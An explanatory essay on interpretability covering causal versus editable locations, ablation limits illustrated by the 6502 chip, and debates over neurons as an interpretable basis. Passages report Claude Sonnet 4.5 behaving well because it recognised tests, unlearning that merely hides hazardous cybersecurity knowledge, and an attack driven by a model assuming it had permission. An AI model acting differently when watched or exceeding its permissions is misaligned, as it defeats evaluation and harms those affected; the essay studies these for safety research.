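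A causal location is a set of components where an intervention changes the behaviour in a specified way without damaging the model more generally. Anyone claiming to have found one should state what replaced the original activations and whether they tested necessity or sufficiency.

An editable location is a region of the weights where an update can change the behaviour. The change should carry over to new wordings and leave unrelated behaviour alone. To show that one region is better than others, the researcher has to edit them all with the same procedure and the same number of adjustable weights. Evidence for one kind of location cannot replace evidence for another. In GPT-J, for example, the causal location of a fact hardly predicted where an edit would succeed.

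Whether a fact counts as localised also depends on how large a location the researcher allows. Ten neurons may be too few to change a behaviour that 100 can change, so a finding that a fact is not localised may mean only that the limit was too strict. A limit of ten neurons is also not comparable to a limit of two layers.

Weight patching combines the causal and editable senses of location. It uses weights from a trained model, so a successful swap is better evidence of where training put a capability than a successful edit with ROME.

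"Location" can also have different meanings when developers try to remove knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone "unlearning" of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. When knowledge is hidden, the weights that make the model fail a question differ from the weights that hold the answer, and a researcher looking for "the location" of the failure could reasonably mean either.

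### Disabling the transistors of a microprocessor

A list of a system's necessary parts does not explain how the system works, even when researchers have complete access to it and perfect control over its parts. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood. The chip belonged to the MOS 6502 family, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console. Another team had photographed the silicon through a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original games.

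Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours. They disabled transistors in the simulation and checked which games would still run. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the other two.

A transistor is a switch that takes part in elementary operations, such as adding or storing binary digits, and the same operations serve every program, so a transistor can be essential to only one of the three games without being specific to that game. Suppose that only one of the games ever subtracts a larger number from a smaller one, and that a certain transistor handles this case. Disabling it would stop that game alone. Someone who labeled it "transistor for this game" would expect a fourth game to be safe, whereas someone who knew that it "handles negative results in subtraction" would correctly expect a failure in any program that needs them. The second description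 requires knowing what the surrounding circuit calculates, which disabling one transistor at a time does not reveal.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) makes a similar point with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and finds that all those with faulty video output have damaged video cards. The finding is correct, but it doesn't explain how a video card produces a picture.

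The comparison with neural networks is closest for ablation on a narrow set of prompts. An attention head that seems necessary for subject–verb agreement might do something more general that the other tested tasks happen not to need. As with the fourth game, the remedy is to test the component on tasks that weren't used to find it.

In other respects, researchers can learn more from a network than Jonas and Kording could from disabled transistors. Patching can insert particular information as well as remove it, and if the output then changes exactly as predicted, this supports a claim about what the component represents. A network's weights also hold both its general machinery and what it has learned about particular subjects, whereas a game's rules are in its program and not in any transistor. A component with a specialised role is therefore more plausible in a network than in a processor.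 But self-repair makes it harder to trust a finding that a component is unnecessary.

### How much explanation is enough

The parable's map of damage would be enough for a technician who wants to replace the video card. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a comparable argument for language models. The lab's interpretability team announced that it had moved from complete reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure success on a concrete task. The team was disappointed with progress towards complete understanding, partly because SAEs leave persistent errors and self-repair obscures the results of interventions.

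The team's main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and their understanding of what was happening in the model was very incomplete.

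Partial understanding was enough to show that the 0% could not be trusted, but it is less clear that 8% is the right figure. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that such an intervention reduces awareness of the test and does not change behaviour through side effects. Verifying this requires some knowledge of the mechanism. The team regards reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It wants researchers to demonstrate their understanding by making predictions that could fail, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

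A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The company's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

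According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decision. Answering such questions takes more than a location but less than a complete account of every head and neuron. In the cybersecurity incidents, researchers learned from edited transcripts that one attack depended mainly on the model's assumption that it had permission. That finding suggests a safeguard even though nobody traced the assumption through the network.

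Others think a much fuller account is within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that researchers had stopped studying individual neurons too early. They had blamed superposition when neurons responded to apparently unrelated things, but Cammarata attributes most of these cases to related meanings that branch off from one another as a neuron develops. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these sides had one main function and only about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

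*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support by examining what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. The neurons that Transluce labelled "Bible verses" had the same kind of description, so it would be worth checking what they add when the model compares 9.8 with 9.11. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be readable even when it is spread out.

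Sceptics question both the evidence and its scope. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Researchers also dispute how many neurons an explanation would have to include. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In one model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of the neurons available for each token raised the loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share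 needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear description, tracing an error through a larger model may involve many more of them.

Readable neurons would make it easier to get from a location to a mechanism, because a researcher could see what each part of the path detects and what it adds. The researcher would still need to know how the parts work together. Engineers could explain a failure in the 6502 processor only because they knew how its transistors worked together, as well as what each one did.

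A repair may need only part of such an account. For the models that overlooked wrong sums, knowing that they computed the right sum too late was enough to design a sensible repair, although knowing which heads controlled the verdict was not.
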